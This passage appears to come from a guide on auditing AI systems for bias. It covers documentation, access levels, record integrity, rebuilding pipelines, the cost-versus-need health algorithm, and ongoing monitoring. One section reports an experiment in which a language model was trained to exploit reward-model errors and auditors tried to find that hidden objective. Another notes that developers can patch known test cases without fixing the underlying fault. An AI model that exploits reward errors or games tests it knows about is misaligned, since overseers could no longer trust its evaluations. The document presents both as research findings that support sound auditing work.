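A useful entry on bias gives details that an auditor can check, such as "version 2.3, tested on 1,840 applicants from March to May; impact ratio for applicants over fifty 0.86; only 31 applicants declared a disability, too few to test". An entry such as "we tested the model for fairness and found no significant issues" is more reassuring but gives almost no information.

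Most public cards resemble the first entry. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% described the model's architecture and measures of performance. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, but rarely in any depth. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage, so an auditor who searches for one heading will miss a lot. It also found that developers seldom update the documentation when they change the model.

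Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, covered far more models on the same site but examined each less carefully. They used a program to turn the pages of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads into standard inventories. Dataset information appeared in 39% of the inventories, technical limitations in 17% and a safety-risk assessment in 10%. Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.2%) were more than a placeholder. Some of these figures are probably too low because the program missed information on the pages. It found no statement of intended use or ethical considerations for any model, which is hard to believe given what Mamirov and colleagues read in their 100 cards. A comparison within the data is more reliable. Limitations appeared in 49% of the inventories where the developer had linked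 a research paper and named a dataset, but in 7% where the developer had done neither, so a missing datasheet suggests that other documentation is more likely to be missing too.

A complete model card may still be inaccurate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claim and the performance independent users get.

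The test report behind the card should identify the exact version tested, the source of the test data, the number of people in each group and every test the team ran, including those the system failed. The report can reveal evaluation bias, such as a test set drawn entirely from one city. It should also list any overlap between the test data and the training data, since overlap inflates the system's scores. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they assessed disclosed this overlap adequately.

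Medical devices are a good place to look for test reports because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 4.5% gave the demographic make-up of the people in the study, and 8.7% gave results separately for different groups. Of the 60 devices with separate results, 49 had them by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity.

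The share of devices with results by group rose from 2.5% among those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% among later ones. A separate review, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Manufacturers may have given the agency more information than it published. Like the studies of model cards, these reviews measure what an outsider can see. An auditor inside the company could find better records or no records at all.

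A release approval should record who approved which version, on what evidence, over whose objections and on what conditions. It is the best record for finding a bias that the company knew about and accepted. An auditor might find that the team tested version 2.1 but the manager approved version 2.3, or that the manager signed four minutes after receiving a 90-page report. The auditor also needs to follow up on the conditions, because "Release, provided that recruiters review all rejections" is a reasonable safeguard only if recruiters have time to review them.

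### Interviews

Some decisions leave no record because nobody saw them as decisions. Interviews can reveal them, and Raji and colleagues want auditors to pay particular attention to what the team's measurements leave out. Their example is the choice between reducing false alarms and reducing missed cases. Engineers may have made it by picking a standard setting, although they were also choosing whom the system should harm when it is wrong. Diakopoulos adds that an audit of how an organisation governs its system may need methods closer to journalism or ethnography, to establish who knew what, and when.

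Memory is unreliable, and people protect themselves and their colleagues. Auditors can get better evidence from interviews by asking about a specific event, such as the day the team dropped a model, and then reading the messages from that day. They should interview junior engineers without their managers present. If five people explain a choice in the same polished phrase, the answer was probably prepared. The most useful question may be which result worried the team most, because the answer points to a test whose results should be in the file.

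### Levels of access

The developer controls how many of these records an auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Example from the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the results | Whether changing a name or a date of birth changes the decision |
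| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some internal information, such as the probability behind each answer | Whether one group's applicants cluster just below the threshold |
| Model internals ("white-box") | The weights and internal calculations, and the ability to train the model further | Whether the model works out an applicant's sex from other details |
| Surrounding material ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Whether cleaning removed older applicants from the data |

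The last row is a separate kind of access, not a higher level than the rows above it. An auditor can have the whole training set without being able to inspect the model's internals, or the reverse.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide evidence about the system itself, not just what its developers intended, as documents do. Queries work on any kind of model, and an auditor can repeat them thousands of times, which would be impossible with a human recruiter.

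Casper and colleagues consider queries useful but describe several ways they can mislead. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also test the system as a whole, so the auditor cannot tell whether an acceptable answer came from the model or from a filter added afterwards.

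Equal results can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two effects cancel out. The screening tool might take an average of 4 points off women's scores for career breaks and add an average of 4 for voluntary work. Women and men would then have the same selection rate, but a woman with a career break and no voluntary work would be at a disadvantage. Ferrara's test calculates how much each feature contributed to each applicant's score, then uses a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the tool is treating the groups differently. The auditor still has to judge whether the difference is justified, since groups with different amounts of relevant experience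 would also have different contributions. Ferrara notes that auditors of hiring and credit systems typically see the inputs and the final ranking but not the formula that connects them.

White-box access can also help show that a model lacks a bias. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect conversations in which it did not do this. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do not, the model cannot be adapting its answers to users' politics. An auditor could check in the same way whether a hiring model distinguishes applicants by sex.

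Surrounding material helps the auditor decide what to test. If an unrepresentative group supplied the training feedback, that suggests particular biases to look for, and the developer's own test results show which areas it has already covered. Diakopoulos points out that the access should match the question. An auditor who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning needs emails more than model weights. Access may also have to come from more than one company. If the screening tool runs on another firm's language model, the tool's maker cannot provide records that only the other firm holds.

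### The hidden-objectives experiment

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a flaw planted in a language model (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). Reward models score a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges, and they make systematic errors. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about such errors, including a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it began to exploit others from the documents that this training had not rewarded. The flaw was therefore a learned tendency to exploit reward models' errors, not discrimination against any group.

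Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without being told what the flaw was. Three teams could examine the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, studied the model's internal calculations and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but the experiment had only four teams, and they differed in skill as well as access. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it included invented documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit. The data behind a biased hiring tool would contain skewed ratings and leave some people out, but no document in it would explain the bias, so auditors with full access might do less well.

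### Protecting trade secrets and personal data

Developers object that auditors could leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues answer with three kinds of safeguard. The technical option is to keep the model on the developer's computers and let auditors send it instructions, so that they can run almost any analysis but cannot copy the weights. In one version, the auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real ones. The physical option is a secure room at the developer's offices. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them. The legal option is a contract with confidentiality terms and penalties, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

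Some of these safeguards weaken the audit. If the developer runs the tests, the auditor has to trust that it ran them on the released model. A developer could also reject an awkward request by calling it a security risk, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes.

Personal data need different protection because the people at risk are the applicants, not the developer. Swapping each name for another that suggests the same sex and ethnicity is better than removing names, which can also remove evidence of bias if the tool reacts to names. Even without the real name, a detailed résumé can identify someone. The auditor also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, so the company cannot delete that information. A separate custodian can hold it and match it to the results inside the secure environment.

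Releasing only totals can still reveal individual results. If an auditor asks how many of 40 applicants over sixty passed, and then asks the same question with one person left out, the difference reveals that person's result. Adding random noise to each answer prevents this, but an error of three people changes the selection rate by 7.5 percentage points in a group of 40, compared with less than 0.1 in a group of 4,000. The noise therefore distorts the figures most for small groups, where an auditor already has the least evidence. It seems better to let auditors see exact counts inside the secure environment and to restrict what they take out.

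### Whether a record is genuine and whether it is complete

An auditor who has every document on the list still has to ask whether the developer could have altered them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have changed it without detection. They wrote the scale for auditing AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, but it also suits development records.

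| Grade | Type of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account of what it did | The system, or anyone who runs it |
| 1 | Logs that the system cannot edit but its provider can | The provider or operator |
| 2 | Signed records whose digests an outside witness holds | A provider that invents the record before signing it |
| 3 | Records from protected hardware that certifies which code produced them | Someone who defeats the hardware |

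A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. By this standard, most of the artefacts in an audit would reach grade 1 at best. The company keeps the datasheet, the experiment log and the approval on its own computers, and could rewrite them before the auditor arrives. Better access does not help with this, because even an auditor who can read every file may be reading revised versions. An easy improvement is to send a digest of each important file to an outsider on the day the team creates it. If the file later matches the digest, nobody has changed it since, although it may have been wrong from the start.

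Ghanem and Al-Bander separate this question from whether the record covers the whole matter. They report measurements from a company that recorded digests for 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of them because its tool might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. The digest of such a page would be genuine, but it would not show that it covered only the beginning, whatever the grade of evidence.

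For this reason, they want every important record to carry a scope declaration covering whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the record leaves out and why. Without a declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that someone observed.

Suppose the screening tool's log contains 6,000 applicants from each of two groups, of whom it selected 1,800 in group A and 1,740 in group B. The impact ratio is 0.97, and digests held by an outsider prove that nobody has altered the log. But the tool logs applicants only after transcribing their recorded interviews, and it rejects anyone whose speech it cannot transcribe, so the log omits 100 people in group A and 1,500 in group B. With them included, the selection rates are 29.5% and 23.2%, and the ratio falls to 0.79. A scope declaration would have had to list those 1,600 people as an exclusion, with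 a reason.

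## Tracing a disparity to the decision that caused it

With complete and genuine records, an auditor can rebuild a system with one decision changed and see whether the disparity shrinks. A company could instead adjust the results, for example by lowering the threshold for group B until the impact ratio reaches 1. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) warns that such fixes often achieve little, can worsen the disparity they target and may hide its source. If managers' ratings caused the gap, the adjusted tool would still rank applicants within each group by the qualities those managers favored. US law has also banned separate cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests since 1991.

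### Rebuilding with one change

The auditor works through four steps.

1. Rebuild the released system from its data, code and settings, and check that it makes the same decisions about the same applicants. If it doesn't, a record is missing or wrong.
2. Rebuild it a few more times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order in which the model receives its examples. The spread of the results shows how far the disparity moves when nobody has changed a decision.
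3. Change one decision, leave the rest alone, and rebuild with the same seeds.
4. Measure disparity and accuracy on the same applicants as before, none of whom were in the training data, and select the same number of people.

An auditor who changes a decision and rebuilds the system only once could mistake random variation for the effect of that decision. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, and measured how often each version preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The overall score varied by about 4 percentage points across the versions, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.

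The test also has to stay the same. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built models that predict from US census data who has public health insurance. They evaluated each model in up to 28 ways, for example by changing which racial groups they compared or which people they included. Their measure of unfairness, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest gap between groups in either kind of error rate. For 94.5% of the models, this measure varied by at least 0.9 across evaluations of the same model.

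In an invented example, the screening tool selects 150 of 500 applicants in group A and 105 of 500 in group B, so group B's selection rate is 0.70 times group A's. The auditor suspects two decisions. The first was to count a missing typing-test score as zero, although the test often fails on the older phones that many people in group B use. The second was to use managers' ratings after six months as the label. The auditor first replaces each missing score with the median score, then goes back to the original version and replaces the label with the share of customers' problems that each employee solved. Every version selects 255 people, and the auditor builds each one with five random seeds.

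| Version | Selected in group A | Selected in group B | Impact ratio (middle run) | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 150 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.74 |
| New treatment of missing data | 148 | 107 | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| New label | 136 | 119 | 0.88 | 0.84–0.92 |

The new treatment of missing data moves two places from group A to group B, well within the variation that a change of seed can produce. The new label moves 14 places, and its lowest ratio is far above the highest ratio for the released version. The auditor can therefore conclude that the choice of label causes much of the gap in this tool. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since z falls from 3.3 to 1.2.

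The test does not prove that the managers were prejudiced. They may have rated everyone honestly but given people in group B the shifts with the angriest customers. The test also does not prove that the new label is the right one. If the company labelled past employees by tossing a coin, the ratio would probably be near 1, but the tool would be useless. The auditor needs separate evidence that solving customers' problems is closer to what the job requires.

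Accuracy is also hard to compare when the models predict different labels. If the old model predicts ratings with 81% accuracy and the new one predicts solved problems with 78%, the old model is not necessarily better. The auditor should score both models on both labels.

### When decisions interact

Suppose the auditor makes both changes at once, and the tool selects 130 people from group A and 125 from group B, a ratio of 0.96. The new treatment of missing data adds 0.02 to the ratio with the old label but 0.08 with the new one, because a model trained on the new label relies more on the typing test, so counting a missing score as zero does more harm. There is therefore no single correct share of the disparity to attribute to the treatment of missing data, and the auditor should report all four ratios. An auditor who stopped investigating missing data after the first test would have missed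 a real fault. Auditors also tested missing data at pymetrics in 2020.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used the same design to find the source of cognitive biases in language models. These are mostly lapses of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", and few of them concern groups of people. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of instructions and answers. The researchers took two pretrained models and two fine-tuning datasets, and trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Replacing only the fine-tuning data would therefore probably leave most of these biases in place.

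The number of combinations grows quickly. Simson and colleagues varied nine decisions with two to five options each and built all 61,440 resulting versions. They found that a random 1% of the versions, about 600, gave almost the same estimates for the decisions that mattered most (a correlation of 0.996 with the full results), but was much less reliable for ranking the minor ones. Rebuilding a small model 600 times is realistic, and an auditor looking for the main cause of a gap seldom needs more.

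### The algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a disparity traced to one decision comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial algorithms to decide who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims.

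The algorithm used the previous year's claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores.

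The scores did not reflect this difference because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. A Black patient with five conditions could therefore have the same expected cost, and the same score, as a White patient with four. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack the transport or time off work to get care, and some Black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them.

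As with managers' ratings, testing the algorithm's predictions only against its own label, cost, could not reveal the problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A check of whether the scores predicted costs equally well for both groups would therefore have found little wrong. Better engineering would not have helped either, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked Black patients too low. The researchers found the fault only because they also had a measure of the patients' health.

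To estimate the size of the effect, they simulated a fairer selection. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among those selected automatically, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This result came from swaps based on how ill the patients turned out to be, which a real algorithm would have to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it did not come from retraining the algorithm.

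In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the label. They trained three models the same way on the hospital's data, excluding race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
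| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The last model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, so whether it counts as less accurate depends on what the programme is for.

The researchers also checked whether the doctors corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement made little difference.

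After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Rebuilding the manufacturer's model with the same inputs and training process, but with a new label that combined health and cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was the strongest test of what caused the disparity, because it changed only one decision in the commercial model itself.

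The paper did not name the product. New York's insurance and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum developed it. The regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost", as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported. This was true, but nobody had disputed it. The company also pointed out that doctors were supposed to use their own knowledge of each patient. This is a better argument in principle, but the enrolment figures undermine it.

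Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that developers often sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

A company could compare labels on a small sample of patients before committing to one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for detecting the biased cost label with data on only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

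### Data, annotation, features and thresholds

If the auditor suspects that the data is unrepresentative, the decision to change is who or what goes into the training set. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 language models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit, a forum whose users don't represent the general public, brought the scores for gender stereotypes closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved the scores for race in opposite directions. On one of the tests, keeping only the highest-rated documents raised stereotyping for one collection of text and lowered it for another. An auditor therefore needs to measure every group again after changing the data, including groups that the change was not meant to help.

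Removing data also leaves the model with less to learn from. If the auditor removes 2,000 younger applicants from the screening tool's training data to balance the ages, a fair comparison is a version trained with 2,000 randomly chosen applicants removed.

Biased annotation can be hard to recognise when nobody involved is called an annotator. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a common kind of hiring tool in which an employer identifies current employees it considers good, and a model looks for applicants who perform similarly in cognitive tests. The managers who pick those employees are in effect labelling the data. Gala and colleagues used real test results to build a simulator in which users decide how much traits such as memory and attention matter. Applying two different definitions of a good employee often led to very different proportions of women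 and men being selected. They suggest asking several managers and weighting their opinions in different ways. An auditor can rebuild the tool with each set of opinions. If the impact ratio depends heavily on which managers picked the employees, the labels are a likely source of the gap.

Instruments can mislabel people too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood through the skin and are less accurate for some racial groups. A model trained to predict their readings would learn the same errors, and a second doctor reading the same display would not detect them.

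Features can stand in for group membership even when developers have removed obvious ones such as race and sex. In Simson and colleagues' experiment, leaving race, sex or both out of the inputs was not by itself among the ten largest influences on fairness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a model of stroke risk that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These are irrelevant to strokes but show that someone sees doctors often, so the model could perform differently for people who rarely do.

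*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows why a model trained on a proxy label can do better without some of the available features, although the usual advice is to include them all and let the model ignore the useless ones. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. That person has probably offended less, because fewer offences lead to three arrests there. But a model that predicts arrests will give that person the higher risk, because the police will still be patrolling heavily there next year. Removing the neighbourhood from the model makes it worse at predicting arrests but can make it better at predicting crime.

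More generally, developers should leave out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, its correlation with the label has the opposite sign from its correlation with the real outcome. An auditor can calculate the first correlation from the training data. To estimate the second, the auditor needs data on the real outcome, perhaps for a small sample, or explicit assumptions about it.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the effect of changing a model's features, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They kept cost as the label and compared a model with 150 features to one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places were available. Removing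 features therefore reduced the harm caused by using cost as the label.

Thresholds are the easiest decision to test because the auditor can apply a new one to saved scores without retraining anything, but a threshold can be hard to judge on its own. Simson and colleagues found that the choice of threshold explained 8% of the variation in fairness by itself, and 31% in combination with how they split the data into training and test sets. A threshold that selected a tenth of the people gave the least fair models when both sets had the same share of insured people, but the fairest models on average with every other way of splitting the data. These percentages may not carry over to other systems because the researchers measured fairness by the largest gap between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could change the result a lot.

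### When nobody can rebuild the system

When a system is too expensive to retrain or an auditor doesn't have the code, saved versions from different points in training can at least show when a bias appeared. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 saved versions of several language models. In one model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. An auditor with that result would look first at the pretraining data, although the timing alone does not show which part was responsible.

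Auditors can also build a substitute. Obermeyer and colleagues could not retrain the commercial algorithm, so they trained their own models on one hospital's patients. A substitute shows what a decision can do in a similar system, which is weaker evidence than auditors would get from changing the released system. If the maker still has the pipeline, the auditor can specify the change and ask the maker to run it, preferably while the auditor watches.

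An auditor of a hiring tool built on another company's language model may be able to change only the instructions, the features and the threshold. If the disparity remains after every change, the cause may lie in the underlying model or in a decision that the auditor could not test. The auditor should then report the cause as unknown.

### Equally accurate models and the search for a less discriminatory one

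Two models can each be wrong about 100 of 500 applicants, but not the same 100. If one makes most of its mistakes by rejecting good applicants in group B, and the other spreads its mistakes evenly, they are equally accurate but have different impact ratios. Such pairs are common because many combinations of features predict the label about equally well, and the one a model learns depends partly on chance. Most of the 61,440 models that Simson and colleagues built performed similarly overall but varied greatly in fairness.

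Models can also make identical predictions based on different factors. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites two such credit models, one influenced by gender and the other by income and tax history.

This matters legally in the United States. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a company can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing a business reason for it. The person suing can then propose an alternative that would serve the company's goals equally well and harm the affected group less. New York's financial regulator says insurers must look for a less biased alternative themselves if their tests find a disproportionate impact, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*.

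Companies object that such a search never ends, because the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. The company decides in advance what it costs to train another model and how much a given reduction in the gap is worth. It keeps training models that meet its accuracy requirement, and stops when

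expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of one more model / value of reducing the gap by one point

If another model costs $200 and the company values each percentage point of reduction at $10,000, it can stop once the expected reduction from the next model falls to 0.02 points. The expected reduction can't be known exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the company can show to a court or an auditor. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than 10.

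The guarantee covers only the kinds of variation the company included. In the invented example, retraining with five new seeds never raised the ratio above 0.74, but changing the label raised it to 0.88. A company could train a thousand models on managers' ratings, obtain a valid certificate and still miss the better tool. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that retraining is one part of a larger search, and suggest that a company that has exhausted retraining should work on other parts of development.

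To check whether a company really searched for a less biased model, the auditor starts with the experiment log. It should show that the team set the accuracy requirement before seeing the results, and that it tried different labels and features as well as different random seeds. The auditor can then rebuild a few rejected models, including any that were almost as accurate as the released one, and test them on new applicants. New data is needed because the model with the smallest gap among 60 was probably lucky on the original test.

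The hardest judgement is how much accuracy a company should give up to reduce a disparity. The US housing department stressed in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out a less discriminatory alternative. The lender Upstart and its outside monitor also disagreed about whether a less discriminatory model was accurate enough. An auditor can narrow such disputes by reporting the loss of accuracy with its margin of error.

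## Monitoring changes during development and after release

An auditor's figures, including the margin of error, apply only to the version of the system tested, the people it judged and the period of the test. The tool that screens applicants for customer-service jobs could pass an audit in March and be seriously biased by June, even if nobody meant to change how it treats people.

The pool of applicants changes if the company starts advertising in a region where many people have an accent that the transcription software handles badly. The model changes whenever engineers retrain it or a supplier updates the language model it is built on, perhaps without telling the engineers. Recruiters may also begin to treat the tool's advice as final.

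Changing the cut-off score can widen the relative gap between groups' pass rates even when the model and the mix of applicants stay the same. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower than group A's. A cut-off that passes 50% of group A passes 40% of group B, so the ratio of B's pass rate to A's is 0.80. If the company receives many more applications and raises the cut-off until only 10% of group A pass, 6.3% of group B will pass, and the ratio falls to 0.63.

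### What a monitoring scheme contains

A monitoring scheme starts with a version record. Every change to the model, data, threshold, written instructions or supplier's components needs an entry with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. The tool should also store its version number with each decision. Otherwise, an auditor reviewing a year of decisions may average a fair version with a biased one. If group B's ratio was 1.0 for nine months under version 4 and 0.70 for three months under version 5, the ratio for the whole year is about 0.93.

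Before each release, the team runs the same bias tests on the new version and the current one, using limits it set beforehand. Minor changes need these tests too, because no one can tell from the size of a change how it will affect each group. Both versions can score the same past applicants, which makes differences much easier to detect. Suppose that, among 200 past applicants from group B, the new version drops 20 whom the current one selected and adds only 2. If the update made no difference to group B's chances, a split that uneven would occur about once in 8,000 tries.

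Some events call for a new review as well as the routine tests, including a new label or data source, use of the system for another job or in another country, a supplier's update, a jump in complaints, and a shift in who applies. The team should define these events with numbers, such as "the share of applicants over fifty moves by five percentage points in a quarter", because a busy team can always decide that a "significant change" has not happened yet.

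Back-testing means repeating the bias tests on the people the tool has assessed since its release. It can catch problems that depend on real applicants and recruiters, so it should cover the recruiters' decisions as well as the tool's recommendations. If the ratio is 0.90 for the recommendations but 0.75 for invitations to interview, replacing the model will not fix most of the gap.

The scheme should also name a person outside the product team who can act on the results by stopping a release or restoring the previous version. It should specify what happens when a test is late, because a team under pressure has a reason to test slowly if the release goes ahead anyway.

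### How often to test

Frequent tests catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a tool that treats everyone alike still fails one test in 20. If an auditor tests each month's applicants separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A company that investigates a false alarm about every other year may stop taking alarms seriously.

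Monitoring can miss a real problem when a group is small. Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 40 in group B apply each month, and an update lowers group B's selection rate from 30% to 21% while group A's stays at 30%. A test on one month's applicants will detect the gap only about one time in four. Pooling five months of applicants raises the chance to about 80%, but by then the tool will have rejected about 18 people in group B whom the old version would have selected.

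Raising the limit for z from 1.96 to 2.87 brings the yearly risk of a false alarm back to 5%. The auditor then needs nine months of applicants instead of five for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Alternatively, the auditor could keep the lower limit and open a review only after two failures in a row. A fair tool has about a 3% chance of failing twice in a row within a year, but the auditor would miss group B's gap more than half the time.

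It therefore makes sense to test large groups monthly and to test small groups using all the applicants the current version has scored. The test for small groups won't work if the company updates the tool every two months, because no version will score the five months of applicants needed. For those groups, the team then has to rely mostly on tests before release, when it can rescore applicants from several years.

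### Continuous auditing by software

Monthly tests are practical only if nobody has to gather the records by hand. *AuditMAI* is a blueprint for software that would gather them. An auditor would start with a question, and the software would suggest which records to use, collect them while the system runs, and link them so that the auditor can search them together. For example, to find out which version of the screening tool rejected the most applicants over fifty last month, the software would have to link the version record, the decision log and the applicants' ages.

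The blueprint came out of two projects. In one, a federal agency used AI to extract key facts from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to track the system's average confidence for each type of fact over time. In the other, a health data platform needed to show that its software had checked patients' consent and to record which software libraries each study used. Neither project involved questions about bias. Tracking average confidence, as the agency's staff wanted to do, could also fail to reveal bias, because the average can hold steady while confidence falls for one group.

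The researchers built part of the design as a prototype called AuditBox and left a full evaluation for later. *AuditMAI* is therefore evidence that software can collect records from very different systems, but not that continuous auditing finds more bias than occasional audits do. Two outside monitors, one at a lender and one at a social network, have published results from several years of repeated checks.

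### The monitorship of Upstart

Upstart runs a lending platform whose AI model predicts whether people will repay personal loans, partly from their education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, published quotes it had requested for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of a loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed during the two and a half months of testing, and that these changes explained about half of the differences. The Center disagreed, and outsiders without Upstart's version records could not check who was right.

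In December 2020 the Center, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Upstart jointly appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four public reports under that title, states that Upstart agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations for as long as the agreement lasted. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) does not say who paid for the work.

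Relman Colfax and its statistical consultants could analyse Upstart's data and the inputs to its model, and train alternative versions of the model. They did not examine marketing, and the final report warns that a lender's approvals can look fair if its marketing has already screened out disadvantaged people. They also left out American Indian, Alaskan Native and multiracial applicants, because their estimates of who belonged to these groups were too unreliable.

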